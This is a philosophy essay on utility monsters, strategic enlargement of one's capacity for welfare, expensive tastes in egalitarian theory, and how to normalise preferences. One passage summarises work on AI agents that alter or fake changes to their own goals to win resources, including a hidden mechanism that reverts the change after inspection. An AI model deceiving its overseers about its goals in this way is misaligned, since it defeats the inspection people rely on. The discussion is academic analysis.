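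Cleo's private gain is largest relative to the rise in the total when the increase in *k* is small. At the starting point, a bit of the resource does as much good for one person as for another, so when a slight increase in *k* shifts a little of it to Cleo, she gains from the shift almost exactly what the others lose. If she raises *k* from 1 to 1.1, she gains about 0.21 points and the total rises by about half that. If she raises it to 100, her gain is only a tenth larger than the rise in the total.

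Barta remarks that what is best for a full utility monster is also best for the total, so utilitarianism seems to license pure egoism for the monster and self-sacrifice for everyone else. It does not license egoism for Cleo at *k* = 3. If she took all hundred units, she would have 30 points and the world's total would also be 30, which is less than it would be if she shared.

Now suppose the change takes years of unpleasant training, which lowers her welfare by 5 points. She still gains 2.66 points overall, so if she cares only about herself she will do it. But total welfare ends at 98.92, which is lower than if she had stayed as she was. The same happens if the training lowers her welfare by any amount between 3.92 and 7.66 points.

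With constant returns the mismatch is far worse, because even a one per cent advantage gets Cleo the whole stock, as it did for Ben. When she raises her *k* from 1 to 1.01, she gains 100 points, the others together lose 99, and the total rises by one.

### When everybody enlarges

If all hundred people go from *k* = 1 to *k* = 3 without giving anything up, each again gets one unit and has three points of welfare. Everyone has gained, and total welfare is 300.

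The result is different if enlargement costs each person 2.5 points. If the other 99 enlarge, the one who holds out gets 0.33 points. Enlarging too would give that person 3 points before costs, and the gain of 2.67 exceeds the cost. The gain is larger still when fewer others have enlarged, so each person does better by enlarging whatever the others do. But once everyone has enlarged, each has half a point after costs, and the total has fallen from 100 to 50.

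*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a race of this sort among artificial general intelligences, AI systems with broad abilities like those of humans. It uses an example from one author's game theory class. A city on the verge of famine asks Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, for help. He destroys its remaining food and offers to free the 70 per cent of people who mutilate themselves most from ever needing to eat. Nearly everyone then either accepts death or mutilates themselves almost to death.

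Miller and colleagues argue that AI systems competing for scarce resources would likewise trade away almost all their original goals for goals that make other agents treat them well. An agreement to limit these changes could leave all of them better off, but each would fear that the others were cheating.

Unlike self-mutilation, which is worth nothing in itself, enlargement gives Cleo and her neighbours two points each even when they all do it. The race harms them only if they each give up more than two points to take part. Losses that large are plausible, though, because each person is tempted by extra resources that no one gets when everyone enlarges.

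### Fixed shares or a charge

One remedy is to fix everyone's share at one unit, whatever they do to themselves. Enlarging then adds 2 points to both Cleo's welfare and the total, before subtracting any welfare she loses in the process, so she enlarges if and only if that loss is less than 2. But she will pass up some changes worth making. She would refuse if the loss were 3, although enlarging and redividing the stock would have produced a net rise of 0.92 in the total. And if she does enlarge, a utilitarian who leaves her with one unit forgoes another 1.92 points, which will make a commitment to fixed shares hard to keep.

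The alternative is to redivide the stock and charge Cleo 3.74 points, the amount the others lose. Economists call this kind of charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. After the charge, she gains 3.92 points, the same as the rise in the total, so enlargement benefits her only when its combined benefit to everyone exceeds its cost.

She can't compensate the other 99 with the resource, because replacing what they lost would take all 7.33 of her extra units and restore the fixed shares. She could compensate them with work, provided that it benefits them as much as it burdens her.

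In the race, where enlargement uses up 2.5 points, fixed shares keep the total at 100 because nobody will give up 2.5 points to gain 2. With a charge, about twenty people enlarge before the next enlargement would use up more points than it adds, and the total rises to about 111. However, whoever sets the charge must know each person's *k* and recalculate the charge as more people enlarge.

### Extra weight for the worse off

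As with Ben, the more priority prioritarians give to the worse off, the less they give Cleo once she has enlarged her capacity. Prioritarians commonly add up *w*^(1−η)/(1−η) for everyone, where *w* is a person's welfare and η measures the strength of the priority. At η = 0 this is total utilitarianism. At η = 1 the formula is undefined, so they use the logarithm of welfare instead. The square-root weighting applied earlier to Ann and Ben corresponds to η = ½.

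A small benefit to someone at level *w* now has moral weight *w*^(−η). If we multiply this weight by the rate at which resources produce welfare and set the result equal for everyone, each person's share is proportional to *k*^(2(1−η)/(1+η)). The exponent is positive when η is below 1, zero when η is 1, and negative when η is above 1. The table shows the effect on Cleo if she raises her *k* to 3 for free. Maximin, in the last row, is the limit as η approaches infinity.

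| Priority | Cleo's units | Cleo's welfare | Change for the other 99 | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0 (total utilitarianism) | 8.33 | 8.66 | −3.74 | +3.92 |
| η = ½ | 2.06 | 4.30 | −0.53 | +2.77 |
| η = 1 (logarithm) | 1 | 3 | 0 | +2 |
| η = 2 | 0.48 | 2.09 | +0.26 | +1.34 |
| maximin | 0.11 | 1.00 | +0.44 | +0.45 |

Above η = 1, a greater capacity means a smaller share, but people would gain by reducing their own capacity only if they wanted resources for some purpose other than their own welfare. If η is 2 and Cleo cuts her *k* to a third, her share doubles to 2.06 units, yet her welfare falls from 1 point to 0.48. Her welfare rises with her *k* in every row of the table, though under maximin it rises by less than 0.005 points.

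Under a strong priority, a person can gain by pretending to have a low capacity to benefit. If Cleo keeps her *k* at 1 and convinces the distributor that it is a third, she gets the 2.06 units and 1.43 points of welfare. According to Barta, Nozick thought that maximin had its own monster problem if the least advantaged become free-riders who make unconditional demands on everyone who contributes. A person who successfully feigns a low capacity would be well placed to make such demands.

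When η is above 1, the others also gain if Cleo really enlarges her capacity, because she then needs less to reach any given level of welfare. She has too little reason to enlarge it, since part of the benefit goes to people who bear none of the burden.

### What the figures assume

The model holds the stock fixed at 100 units. If greater capacity also made Cleo more productive, her neighbours might gain from it even under total utilitarianism. If large transfers discouraged people from working, her neighbours would lose more than the table shows. The results also depend on the square root, as the case of constant returns shows, and on there being a common scale on which Cleo's *k* is three times everyone else's.

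Prioritarians need the zero point of that scale to be non-arbitrary. Suppose everyone has 10 extra points of welfare from friendship, whatever their share. A total utilitarian divides the stock exactly as before, because adding the same amount to everyone's welfare doesn't change how much good another unit would do. But under the logarithm, Cleo at *k* = 3 now gets about four units instead of one. Tripling what she gets from the resource no longer triples her total welfare, so it raises the good a further unit would do her by more than it lowers the weight of her claim. Under logarithmic priority, enlargement therefore leaves the division unchanged only if welfare is zero when a person's share is zero.

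The prioritarian formulas also assume that everyone's welfare is positive. Negative numbers have no real logarithm or square root, so a different formula is needed for people whose welfare is negative, such as someone in agony.

### Lies and new needs

A distributor who hears that Cleo now has *k* = 3 should ask what changed, because the figure might be false, or it might be true but result from something that made her life worse.

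If she only claims that her *k* is 3, she still receives 8.33 units, but they bring her 2.89 points instead of 8.66. The others lose as much as before, and the total falls to 98.15. She therefore gains by lying, but much less than she would by really enlarging her capacity, if doing so requires little of her.

An agent that wants something other than its own welfare will often do better to fake a change in itself than to make one. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents who can share $100 if they agree on how to split it, and otherwise get nothing. An agent that gives itself an enormous aversion to accepting less than $80 will probably be offered $80, though two such agents would both get nothing. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent that changes its goals only to influence others would do better to fake the change, because it could then keep pursuing its old goals. Others know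 this and look for evidence that is hard to fake, so an agent that really has changed has a reason to make its inner workings easy to inspect.

The same paper raises the possibility of a hidden mechanism that later switches the agent back. Cleo, for example, could show a real *k* of 3 on the day of the division and return to *k* = 1 once she had the units. From then on, she would benefit no more from them than if she had lied about her *k*.

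Inspection does not protect against people who make themselves needier. *Bentham's Mugging* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a mugger who promises Jeremy Bentham that he will cut off his own finger unless Bentham gives him ten pounds. Bentham thinks he could put the money to better use himself, but a finger is worth more than ten pounds, and the mugger says he always keeps his word. When the mugger threatens to cut off two fingers instead, Bentham pays.

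To model something like this, suppose Cleo gives herself a painful condition that lowers her welfare by 6 points, and the resource eases it so well that each unit now does her three times as much good. At any share she could hope to get, she is worse off than she would be with the same share and no condition. With one unit, her welfare would be −3. But the distributor sees only that her *k* is 3, which is true, and gives her 8.33 units.

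| What Cleo does | Her units | Her welfare | The total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| really enlarges, for free | 8.33 | 8.66 | 103.92 |
| falsely reports *k* = 3 | 8.33 | 2.89 | 98.15 |
| makes herself ill | 8.33 | 2.66 | 97.92 |

She has made herself ill and ended up better off. Arithmetically, the illness is an increase in her capacity to benefit that also lowers her welfare by 6 points, so there is no sharp line between becoming better at enjoying things at some loss to herself and becoming needier. Ronald Dworkin's Louis, who cultivates expensive tastes, also chooses to become needier, but the rule that rewards him equalizes welfare rather than maximizing its sum.

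A charge of 3.74 points would make both the lie and the illness unprofitable, because Cleo's gain after the charge would again equal the change in the total. But people who fall ill through bad luck impose the same loss on everyone else, so charging Cleo but not them requires someone to find out which illnesses are deliberate.

### Whether enlargement is an exploit

In Gustafsson's dialogue, the mugging leads the character Bentham to conclude that a plausible moral theory shouldn't leave its followers open to such exploitation. But the mugger doesn't become any better at enjoying money, so the dialogue doesn't show that a person who really increases their capacity to benefit is also exploiting those followers.

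A total utilitarian can reasonably deny that Cleo's enlargement of her capacity is like the mugging of Bentham. The world would have been better if the mugger had never approached Bentham, whereas Cleo's free enlargement adds 3.92 points of welfare. Someone who learns to read can benefit more from a library's books than before, and nobody thinks it is cheating for them to ask to borrow some. Barta takes a similar view of unequal shares in general, noting that a taller person may need slightly more food and that a dying patient needs a doctor more urgently than someone with a minor injury.

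Those two examples give Cleo's case little support. The tall person and the patient need more to reach the level other people are already at, while Cleo with one unit is already three times as well off as her neighbours. Giving her more takes from the worse off to benefit the better off. This objection is serious, but prioritarians make it to any utility monster, and it would be just as strong if Cleo had been born with *k* = 3.

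The charge of exploitation has more force when enlargement itself lowers welfare. The training described earlier lowers Cleo's welfare by 5 points, and nobody can undo that loss once she has finished. The total will then be 98.92 if she gets 8.33 units and 97 if she stays at one, so a total utilitarian gives her the 8.33 units. Cleo can predict this, so she trains. The distributor has made the best choice available at the time, yet the total is lower than if Cleo had expected a refusal. Bentham is in the same position as the distributor when he pays.

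Utilitarians can answer that Cleo acted wrongly, because she too ought to have promoted the greatest sum of welfare. If everybody did that, nobody would undertake training that lowered the sum. This is correct, but a distributor also has to deal with people who aren't utilitarians, such as Gustafsson's mugger.

A better answer is that costly enlargement is a loss by the utilitarian's own standard, the greatest total welfare. The fault lies in the policy of always dividing resources to suit whatever capacities people have. Utilitarians have good reasons of their own to give up that policy when it encourages people to waste welfare, and they can do so while still holding that more total welfare is better.

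#### The price of a restriction

Replacing the policy is harder than criticising it, and Gustafsson's Bentham tries several repairs. He first becomes a rule utilitarian, who does his part in whatever combination of everyone's acts would be best. That combination doesn't include paying a man to keep his fingers, so the threat fails. The mugger then asks for ten pounds to take a course that would turn him into an altruist. He doesn't intend to take it, but in the best combination of acts Bentham pays and the mugger enrols, so Bentham ought to pay. It doesn't help Bentham to assume only that the overwhelming majority will adopt the best rules, because the mugger says he would adopt them too if most people did.

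Next, Bentham decides to ignore any harm the victim can still avoid. The mugger then makes a binding arrangement with a thug, who will cut off the finger whatever the mugger does. An equivalent rule for Cleo would exclude any capacity she could still give up, and she could get round it by making her enlargement irreversible.

Bentham could close that gap by ignoring harms that people could have avoided in the past. He refuses, because he thinks we should save a drowning person even if they chose to enter the water. The corresponding rule for capacities would also exclude a person who had learned to read. As a last resort, Bentham adds a ban on being mugged to his theory, and the mugger complains that this is vague and ad hoc. A ban on rewarding strategic enlargement would have a similar problem. Two people might have the same operation, one for the joy of it and the other to get a larger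 share, and their later capacity to benefit would not show who had which motive.

#### Regretting a claim and still honouring it

Someone can consistently wish that Cleo had never enlarged and still give her the units. Readers of *Humans are utility monsters* argued about a similar case, an innocent being that suffers unimaginably whenever it isn't given five dollars. One asked why anyone who would prefer that there were no such monster, even a happy one, doesn't simply kill it. Another replied that killing someone who is alive and asking not to die is very different from preferring that they never be born. The same distinction applies to a capacity. Discouraging Cleo before she enlarges takes nothing from her that she has, but leaving her with one unit afterwards withholds benefits she would really feel.

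#### Limits on what people make of themselves

Most published worries about people who multiply their own claims concern the number of beings, not one being's capacity for welfare. Schwitzgebel, in *Strange Intelligence*, discusses utility monsters alongside beings that can divide and merge at will, and Briggs and Nolan, in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, derive a new kind of monster from fission. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being superhumanly efficient at deriving welfare from resources, and they note that existing digital minds could gain by running faster. But the restrictions they propose target reproduction. If people could duplicate themselves at will, they might have to share one vote with their copies, and prospective parents might have to post a bond to cover their children's needs.

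*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) gives a reason for such limits that would also apply to Cleo. It suggests that the law might give copies from illegal mass-replication less political power than similar minds with a different origin, partly to reduce the incentive to make such copies. The copies could still have the same moral status as everyone else.

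The same reasoning, applied to enlargement, would give Cleo fewer units than a neighbour born with *k* = 3, although either of them would benefit equally from each unit. A total utilitarian can justify treating her worse only on the grounds that other people would otherwise give up too much to follow her example.

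## A person who acquires expensive tastes

Total utilitarians give Cleo more because she has become better at turning resources into welfare, whereas an egalitarian who wants everyone to have equal welfare would give more to someone who had become worse at it. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used this as an objection to equality of welfare in *What Is Equality?* (1981). That ideal requires moving resources between people until no further transfer would make their welfare more equal. Dworkin imagines a wealthy man drawing up his will. One of his children is blind, and another is a playboy with expensive tastes. Equality of welfare explains why the blind child should inherit more than the others. But it also implies that the playboy should inherit more, because he needs champagne to be as content as other people are with beer, and most people don't think he should get more for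 that reason.

Dworkin sharpens the objection with the example of Louis, who acquires such tastes on purpose. Louis lives in a society where everyone has equal welfare and happens to have equal wealth. He trains himself to want ancient claret and plovers' eggs, hoping to make his life better. The same income now leaves him less satisfied than his neighbours, so a society committed to equal welfare has to take money from them and give it to him.

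### Louis's claim in numbers

Suppose Louis is one of the hundred people who share a hundred units, and each person's welfare is again *k* times the square root of their share. His new tastes halve his *k*, from 1 to ½. One unit now gives him half a point of welfare, but gives everyone else a full point. He needs four times as much as anyone else to be equally well off, so the distributor splits the stock into 103 equal parts and gives him four, or 3.88 units. Everyone, including Louis, then has about 0.985 points.

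The table compares Louis with Cleo, who raised her *k* to 3. Each of them is the only unusual person among the hundred.

| What the distributor aims at | Louis's units | Louis's welfare | Cleo's units | Cleo's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the greatest sum of welfare | 0.25 | 0.25 | 8.33 | 8.66 |
| equal resources | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 3 |
| equal welfare | 3.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

If nobody compensated Louis for his new tastes, he would lose half a point of welfare and other people would lose nothing. Equalizing welfare raises the combined loss to 1.47 points, and Louis bears only a hundredth of it.

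Total utilitarianism and equal welfare sometimes favour the same person. When Cleo made herself ill in a way that tripled her *k*, a total utilitarian gave her 8.33 units. An egalitarian about welfare would give her 5.41, because she is badly off without them. Studebaker (2013), in *Expensive Tastes and Utility Monsters*, describes a brother who gets less out of a small income than Studebaker does, and more out of a large one. Such a man could claim extra under equal welfare while everybody is poor and under total utilitarianism once everybody is rich. Studebaker doubts that anyone would sensibly choose to be like this, since few people get the large income.

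### Whether anyone has a reason to do it

Louis ends up with slightly less welfare than he started with. In *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, Kaplow (2006) calls it "prima facie irrational" to choose such tastes, and complains that philosophers who argue about them rarely ask why anyone would do so.

Part of the puzzle comes from the word "expensive". Suppose one person likes a $5 good and another likes a $10 good that gives twice the benefit. They do equally well on equal incomes, so the second person's taste is not expensive in the sense that matters here. A connoisseur who gets far more from a bottle of claret than other people get from the same money's worth of beer is like Cleo, not Louis.

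When a taste really does leave people with less welfare from the same income, Kaplow finds that none of the usual rules gives them an incentive to acquire it. If society equalizes welfare completely, Louis can at best be no worse off than before, though in a population of millions his loss would be too small to notice. If compensation is only partial, he loses. Under a utilitarian distribution he may lose twice, because he gets less welfare from his share and the share then shrinks. In the table, his welfare falls to a quarter of a point. People therefore have reason to acquire cheap tastes, though compensation weakens that reason. Compensation may also make people careless about acquiring expensive tastes by accident, as insurance can make them careless about fire.

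Dworkin considered some possible motives. *The Role of Welfare in an Egalitarian Metric*, a thesis that goes through his argument step by step, begins with the possibility that Louis is lying. Louis gains if he pretends to need claret and spends the money on something he already likes, but a society can punish that as fraud. If his change of taste is sincere and he cares only about the kind of welfare that society equalizes, he makes himself worse off.

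Louis's plan makes more sense if society equalizes enjoyment but he wants above all to lead a cultivated life. He gives up about a hundredth of a point of enjoyment and gets nearly four times his old income to spend on the life he admires, and his neighbours pay for it. The thesis objects that this looks like taking advantage of them.

Alternatively, society might equalize how successful people judge their lives to be, and Louis might have come to see his old life as shallow. If he had known this at the start, he would have received a larger share then. Dworkin thinks an egalitarian about welfare has no good reason to refuse him one now.

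Kaplow's argument makes Louis less of a practical worry, but it offers no such comfort about Cleo, whose motive is no mystery.

### Shares that don't depend on tastes

Dworkin argues that Louis may make what he can of his life with a fair share of resources, but may not take part of anyone else's. He defines a fair share without reference to welfare, using an imaginary auction in which people with equal means bid for everything. What each person pays for a thing depends on how much others wanted it. Nobody then has reason to envy another person's whole bundle, including the work that went into it, because they could have bought that bundle themselves. Louis can bid for plovers' eggs like anyone else, but if they are expensive, buying them will leave him with less of other things. In the model, he stays at one unit and half a point.

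Dworkin would compensate people for handicaps, which he counts as a lack of resources, and for cravings they wish they didn't have, but not for tastes they are glad to have.

John Rawls reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He compared people's shares of what he called primary goods, such as income and basic liberties, which are useful whatever one's aims are. *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989) reports his example of two people, one content with milk, bread and beans and the other distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Rawls argued that because citizens help to form their own preferences, the second person cannot ask others to compensate them for their own lack of foresight or self-discipline.

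Cohen, himself an egalitarian, finds this hard to reconcile with Rawls's view of effort. Rawls refused to reward effort because he thought that people's willingness to work hard depends partly on natural gifts, and that nobody can separate the luck from the merit. If people who are partly responsible for their effort get no reward for it, it is odd that people who are partly responsible for their tastes should bear the full penalty.

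The thesis on Dworkin replies more bluntly that a taste is expensive only in terms of resources, so a person who cares about equal welfare need not be embarrassed by expensive tastes. Louis has more units than his neighbours but no more welfare. This reply is consistent, but it leaves out an objection that his neighbours could make in terms of welfare alone: each of them is worse off than before because of a change that Louis made deliberately and could have avoided.

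Equality of resources also seems too harsh on people who never set out to acquire an expensive taste. Cohen describes a man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would prevent. He can move his arms well, so his claim to the medicine must rest on the pain, which is a matter of welfare. His legs are paralysed, and egalitarians would give him a wheelchair without first asking how unhappy he was. They would also give one to Tiny Tim, the cheerful disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, although his happy temperament means that he needs little to have a high level of welfare. Cohen concludes that both resources and welfare matter.

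### Tastes that people choose and tastes they cannot help

Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, keeps welfare as the measure but equalizes people's opportunities to get it. Each person's possible lives form a decision tree, with a branch for each choice and an expected amount of welfare at the end of each path. Opportunities are equal when everyone's best path has the same expected welfare, everyone's second-best path does too, and so on down. Arneson adds that people must be equally able to see and follow these paths, unless they are responsible for being worse at it or have better options to make up for it. If two people with equal prospects choose to gamble against each other, the loser has no complaint. Louis has none either, because his options were as good as his neighbours' and he chose one with less expected welfare.

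But Arneson excuses someone whose new preference is better considered than the old one. A person who changes religion after careful thought may find the new aims harder to achieve, but satisfying them should count for more than satisfying the old ones. This would excuse Louis if he were right that his old life was shallow, but not if he had merely come to prefer claret to beer.

Cohen agrees that society should refuse Louis, but only because Louis chose his taste. He contrasts Louis with Paul, who loves photography but cannot afford it. Fred loves fishing, which both he and Paul can afford. On Dworkin's view, Paul has no complaint, since he could go fishing too. But Paul hates fishing and has never been able to help hating it, and Cohen would subsidize his photography. In Cohen's view, an egalitarian should ask whether a person could have avoided a disadvantage and whether they could overcome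 it now. If they could not have avoided it but can overcome it now, they can usually claim only the cost of overcoming it. *The Taste Approach* examines a related policy, in which people make their tastes less expensive rather than asking others to pay for them.

Cohen also discusses a case of Dworkin's that is closer to Cleo's. Jude starts with such modest desires that he needs far less money than other people to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Then he reads Hemingway, develops a passion for bullfights and needs more money, though still less than anyone else. Under Arneson's principle, he would keep only his original small share, because he could have avoided developing the taste. Under equality of resources, he would get a full share. Cohen would give him enough for the trip to Spain but expects him to accept somewhat less than a full share, because he gets so much welfare from what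 he has. Cohen admits he is somewhat uncomfortable with this answer, which depends on counting both resources and welfare as advantages without a rule for combining them. If Cohen is right about Jude, a person who was always good at turning resources into welfare should get less than an equal share, while a total utilitarian would give them more.

### Whether the choice test works

Dworkin replied that the choice test amounts to plain equality of welfare. He argued that people cultivate tastes because of other tastes that they never cultivated, as *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (Knight 2009) explains. Louis trained himself to like claret because he already wanted to be a refined person, and he did not choose to want that. If this is true of every taste, none is really chosen, and society has to compensate people for all of them.

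Cohen replied that a difference of principle would remain. Someone who compensated every taste only because all of them turned out to be unchosen would not compensate a chosen one, whereas a plain egalitarian about welfare would. The argument also assumes that a choice counts only if the person chose every desire behind it. Nobody could meet that condition, even when deciding to gamble, and defenders of the choice test need not accept it. Louis knew what he was doing, already had a perfectly good life and could have stopped, and we ordinarily hold people responsible under those conditions. But Cohen and Arneson sometimes mean a deeper responsibility that depends on free will. If nobody has that kind, their principle recommends the same things as equality of welfare, though for different reasons.

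Cohen later changed the test, which created new problems. He clarified that compensation depends on responsibility for a taste's cost, not for the taste itself. In Knight's example, Steve and Harry each have £10. Steve gets 10 units of welfare from a £10 steak, while Harry gets 10 from each £2 hamburger, so Harry can reach 50 units and Steve only 10. Steve deliberately acquired his taste when steaks also cost £2. If he could not have foreseen the price rise, he chose the taste but not the disadvantage, and Cohen would compensate him.

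Cohen also came to think that people should not have to pay for a taste they cultivated because they judged its object valuable, since we cannot reasonably expect them to act against that judgement. They would still have to pay for chosen tastes that do not rest on a judgement of value, such as his own taste for Diet Coke.

Knight argues that hardly any tastes of that kind exist. Someone who tries Diet Coke on purpose does so for a reason, perhaps curiosity or a belief in living spontaneously. If we may not expect people to act against a judgement that claret is worth loving, it is hard to see why we may expect them to act against a judgement that new things are worth trying. The only people left are those who drink Diet Coke on pure impulse, and Knight thinks they are, if anything, less responsible than the others. Cohen's revised view is therefore very close to equality of welfare, and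 Louis, who acted on a judgement about how to live, regains his claim. This criticism of the revision seems right to me, but it does not apply to Cohen's original test.

Knight proposes keeping that test but allowing that a strong conviction may reduce a person's responsibility, more in some cases than in others.

Philosophers now call this family of views luck egalitarianism, though Dworkin rejected the name for his own theory. *Luck egalitarianism* (Brouwer and Kloeg 2025) reports a disagreement over whether people should be held responsible for what they chose or only for what they controlled. For example, a motorcyclist rides recklessly and has an accident that would have happened even if he had ridden carefully. He chose the risk but had no control over whether he crashed.

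Critics also find luck egalitarianism too harsh. Elizabeth Anderson, who coined the term, imagines an ambulance crew leaving an uninsured driver to die because he caused the crash. Most luck egalitarians want to avoid that result, so they need a further principle about how far people should bear the consequences of their choices. Such a principle might let us refuse to pay for Louis's claret but still feed him if his tastes left him starving.

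Another objection is that officials would have to pry into people's lives. Jonathan Wolff complains that people claiming help would have to prove humiliating things about themselves, such as that they cannot find work when others can. An official deciding whether Paul could have learned to like fishing would have to ask him strange and personal questions.

### How a capacity arose

A responsibility test lets a distributor treat two people differently even if they would benefit equally from every unit. Suppose one of Cleo's neighbours was born with *k* = 3, while Cleo reached *k* = 3 through training that everyone else could have done too. A total utilitarian gives each of the two 7.76 units, unless rewarding Cleo would set a harmful example.

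Arneson's principle gives neither of them a larger share. The others may even have a claim to some of the neighbour's unit, because the neighbour started with better prospects than everyone else through sheer luck. They have no such claim on Cleo if they passed up the same opportunity, so she keeps her one unit and the three points it brings her. But if only rich people could afford the training, her advantage would also be partly luck, and the others could ask for compensation.

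The test also distinguishes a person who falls ill through bad luck, who gets help, from a person who makes themselves ill to get a larger share, who does not. A charge on Cleo could not make this distinction. Making her condition irreversible would not help Cleo, because she could have avoided it. But Gustafsson's Bentham rejected such a rule because it would deny help to swimmers who chose to enter the water, and Anderson's example of the driver raises the same difficulty.

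Accepting this doesn't require counting Cleo's interests for less because of how she acquired them. The distributor can give her pain the same weight as a neighbour's and still deny that she may increase her share by increasing her own capacity for welfare.

The test works less well when one person makes the choice and another has to live with it. If parents give their child costly needs to win a larger share for the household, the child did not choose those needs, so a luck egalitarian has to meet them in full.

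## An agent that strengthens its own preferences

Louis changed what he wanted and became harder to satisfy. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, an agent might do better to keep the same wants and make them stronger. Satisfying a strong preference presumably adds more welfare than satisfying a weak one, so an agent that made all its preferences a thousand times stronger would seem to become a utility monster. But it is hard to say what that change would consist of.

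### Strength without a unit

The standard way to measure preferences, developed by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, uses choices between gambles. Suppose two agents, A and B, have a joint budget and four options. W wastes the money, X is A's favourite plan, Z is B's favourite, and Y is a compromise. To measure B's preferences, we assign 1 to Z and 0 to W, its worst option. Then we offer B a choice between Y for certain and a gamble that yields Z with probability *p* and W otherwise. If B is indifferent when *p* is 0.8, we assign 0.8 to Y. These numbers form B's utility function, and B always picks the gamble with the highest average number.

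If all of B's utilities are multiplied by 1,000, Y is worth 800 and Z is worth 1,000, but B is still indifferent between Y and an 80 per cent chance of Z, and all its other choices stay the same too. The numbers show that moving from W to Y matters to B four times as much as moving from Y to Z, but not how B's preferences compare with A's. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, point out that utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference between coffee and tea is twice as strong as Bob's between beer and vodka. Yet we make comparisons like this all the time. According to *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), data about choices can never settle the scale, so whoever adds up the numbers has to choose it.

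The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if every individual and society as a whole choose consistently among gambles, and society prefers whatever everybody prefers, social welfare must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. But his theorem does not identify the weights, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) note in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. Suppose A's utilities for W, X, Y and Z are 0, 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and B's are 0, 0, 0.8 and 1. If B's weight is less than half of A's, X has the greatest sum. If it is more than twice A's, Z does. If it is between those two values, the compromise, Y, has the greatest sum.

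A planner who adds up whatever numbers the agents supply therefore lets them choose their own weights. If B multiplies its numbers by 1,000, Z scores 1,000.2 and Y scores 800.6, so the planner chooses Z, B's favourite, though tripling them would have been enough. Only the units have changed, so B has not become anything like Nozick's monster. A hedonist can reply that the intensity of pleasure is a real quantity, which B cannot increase by relabelling it. Someone who defines the strength of a preference by the choices it leads to cannot give this reply.

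### Putting everyone on one scale

Normalisation blocks this move by rescaling each individual's preferences to a common range or spread before adding them. The simplest version is the zero-one rule, which gives each agent's worst option 0 and its best option 1. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) used the title as their name for the view that we should maximise the sum of these numbers. They derived this view from weakened versions of conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved no rule could satisfy together.

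Arrow required that a choice among some options not depend on how people feel about other options. Peitler and Schlag criticize this requirement with Pearce's example of five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer an outcome in which they each get 1,001 toys to one in which they each get 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness, and dies horribly in the first outcome but is cured in the second. If we look only at who prefers which outcome, the first wins by four to one. To see how little the extra toy matters, we need to know how each child would rank it against other things, such as not dying. On this approach, the strength of a preference is its size relative to the agent's other preferences.

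It then matters which other preferences we include. Peitler and Schlag axiomatise two versions of the zero-one rule, one scaled to the options currently available and the other to every possible option. The first can be manipulated by adding options. Suppose somebody adds an option V that is no worse for B than W, but for A is one and a half times as far below W as W is below X. A's numbers for X, Y and Z become 1, 0.84 and 0.68, because V has stretched the scale. Z now scores 1.68 and Y scores 1.64, so B gets its favourite plan because of an option that nobody would choose. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) reports that Arrow had already noticed this sensitivity to options that are worse for everyone.

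Scaling to every possible option removes the trick, but it rewards agents for having narrow concerns. If dread of some remote catastrophe takes up nine tenths of B's scale, its preferences about the budget have to fit into the remaining tenth. If B lost the dread, it would have ten times as much influence over the budget.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of an agent's numbers from their mean. They write mainly about how to act when unsure which moral theory is true, but they expect their arguments to bear on comparisons between people too. They object that the zero-one rule depends only on the extremes. Their character Sophie has 99 per cent confidence in a form of utilitarianism on which outcomes can be as bad as ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent confidence in a theory that forbids all lies. The zero-one rule counts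 a lie on the second theory as equally bad as those ten billion lives on the first, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family.

Their positive argument is geometric. If each option is an axis, a utility function is a point, and the functions that assign every option the same utility form a line. The further an agent's point is from that line, the more say the agent has, so giving everyone an equal say means putting everyone's point at the same distance. The ordinary distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distance means equal variance. But another natural measure of distance leads back to the zero-one rule, which weakens the argument. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, also argues that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that every moral theory under consideration ranks below the opposite series.

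Equal say has a clear appeal for anyone worried about utility monsters. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord mention that even if one individual really had enormously strong preferences, we might think it unfair to let them dominate, and so count those preferences at less than their full strength. This would limit the monster's influence without denying that it exists. But it also means knowingly accepting a smaller sum of welfare, which a total utilitarian will not do.

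### Reshaping instead of rescaling

Multiplying B's numbers by 1,000 has no effect under the zero-one rule, because the rule rescales 0, 0, 800 and 1,000 back to 0, 0, 0.8 and 1. But B can still change the proportions. For example, its number for the compromise, Y, could fall from 0.8 to 0.1 if it came to find Y almost worthless.

| Option | A | B at first | Sum | B after the change | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
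| W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Z | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

Z now wins. By their original preferences, B has gained 0.2 and A has lost 0.4. B would have achieved the same result with any number for Y below 0.6. Equal variance does not prevent this either, although B's number for Y then has to fall slightly further, to about 0.56.

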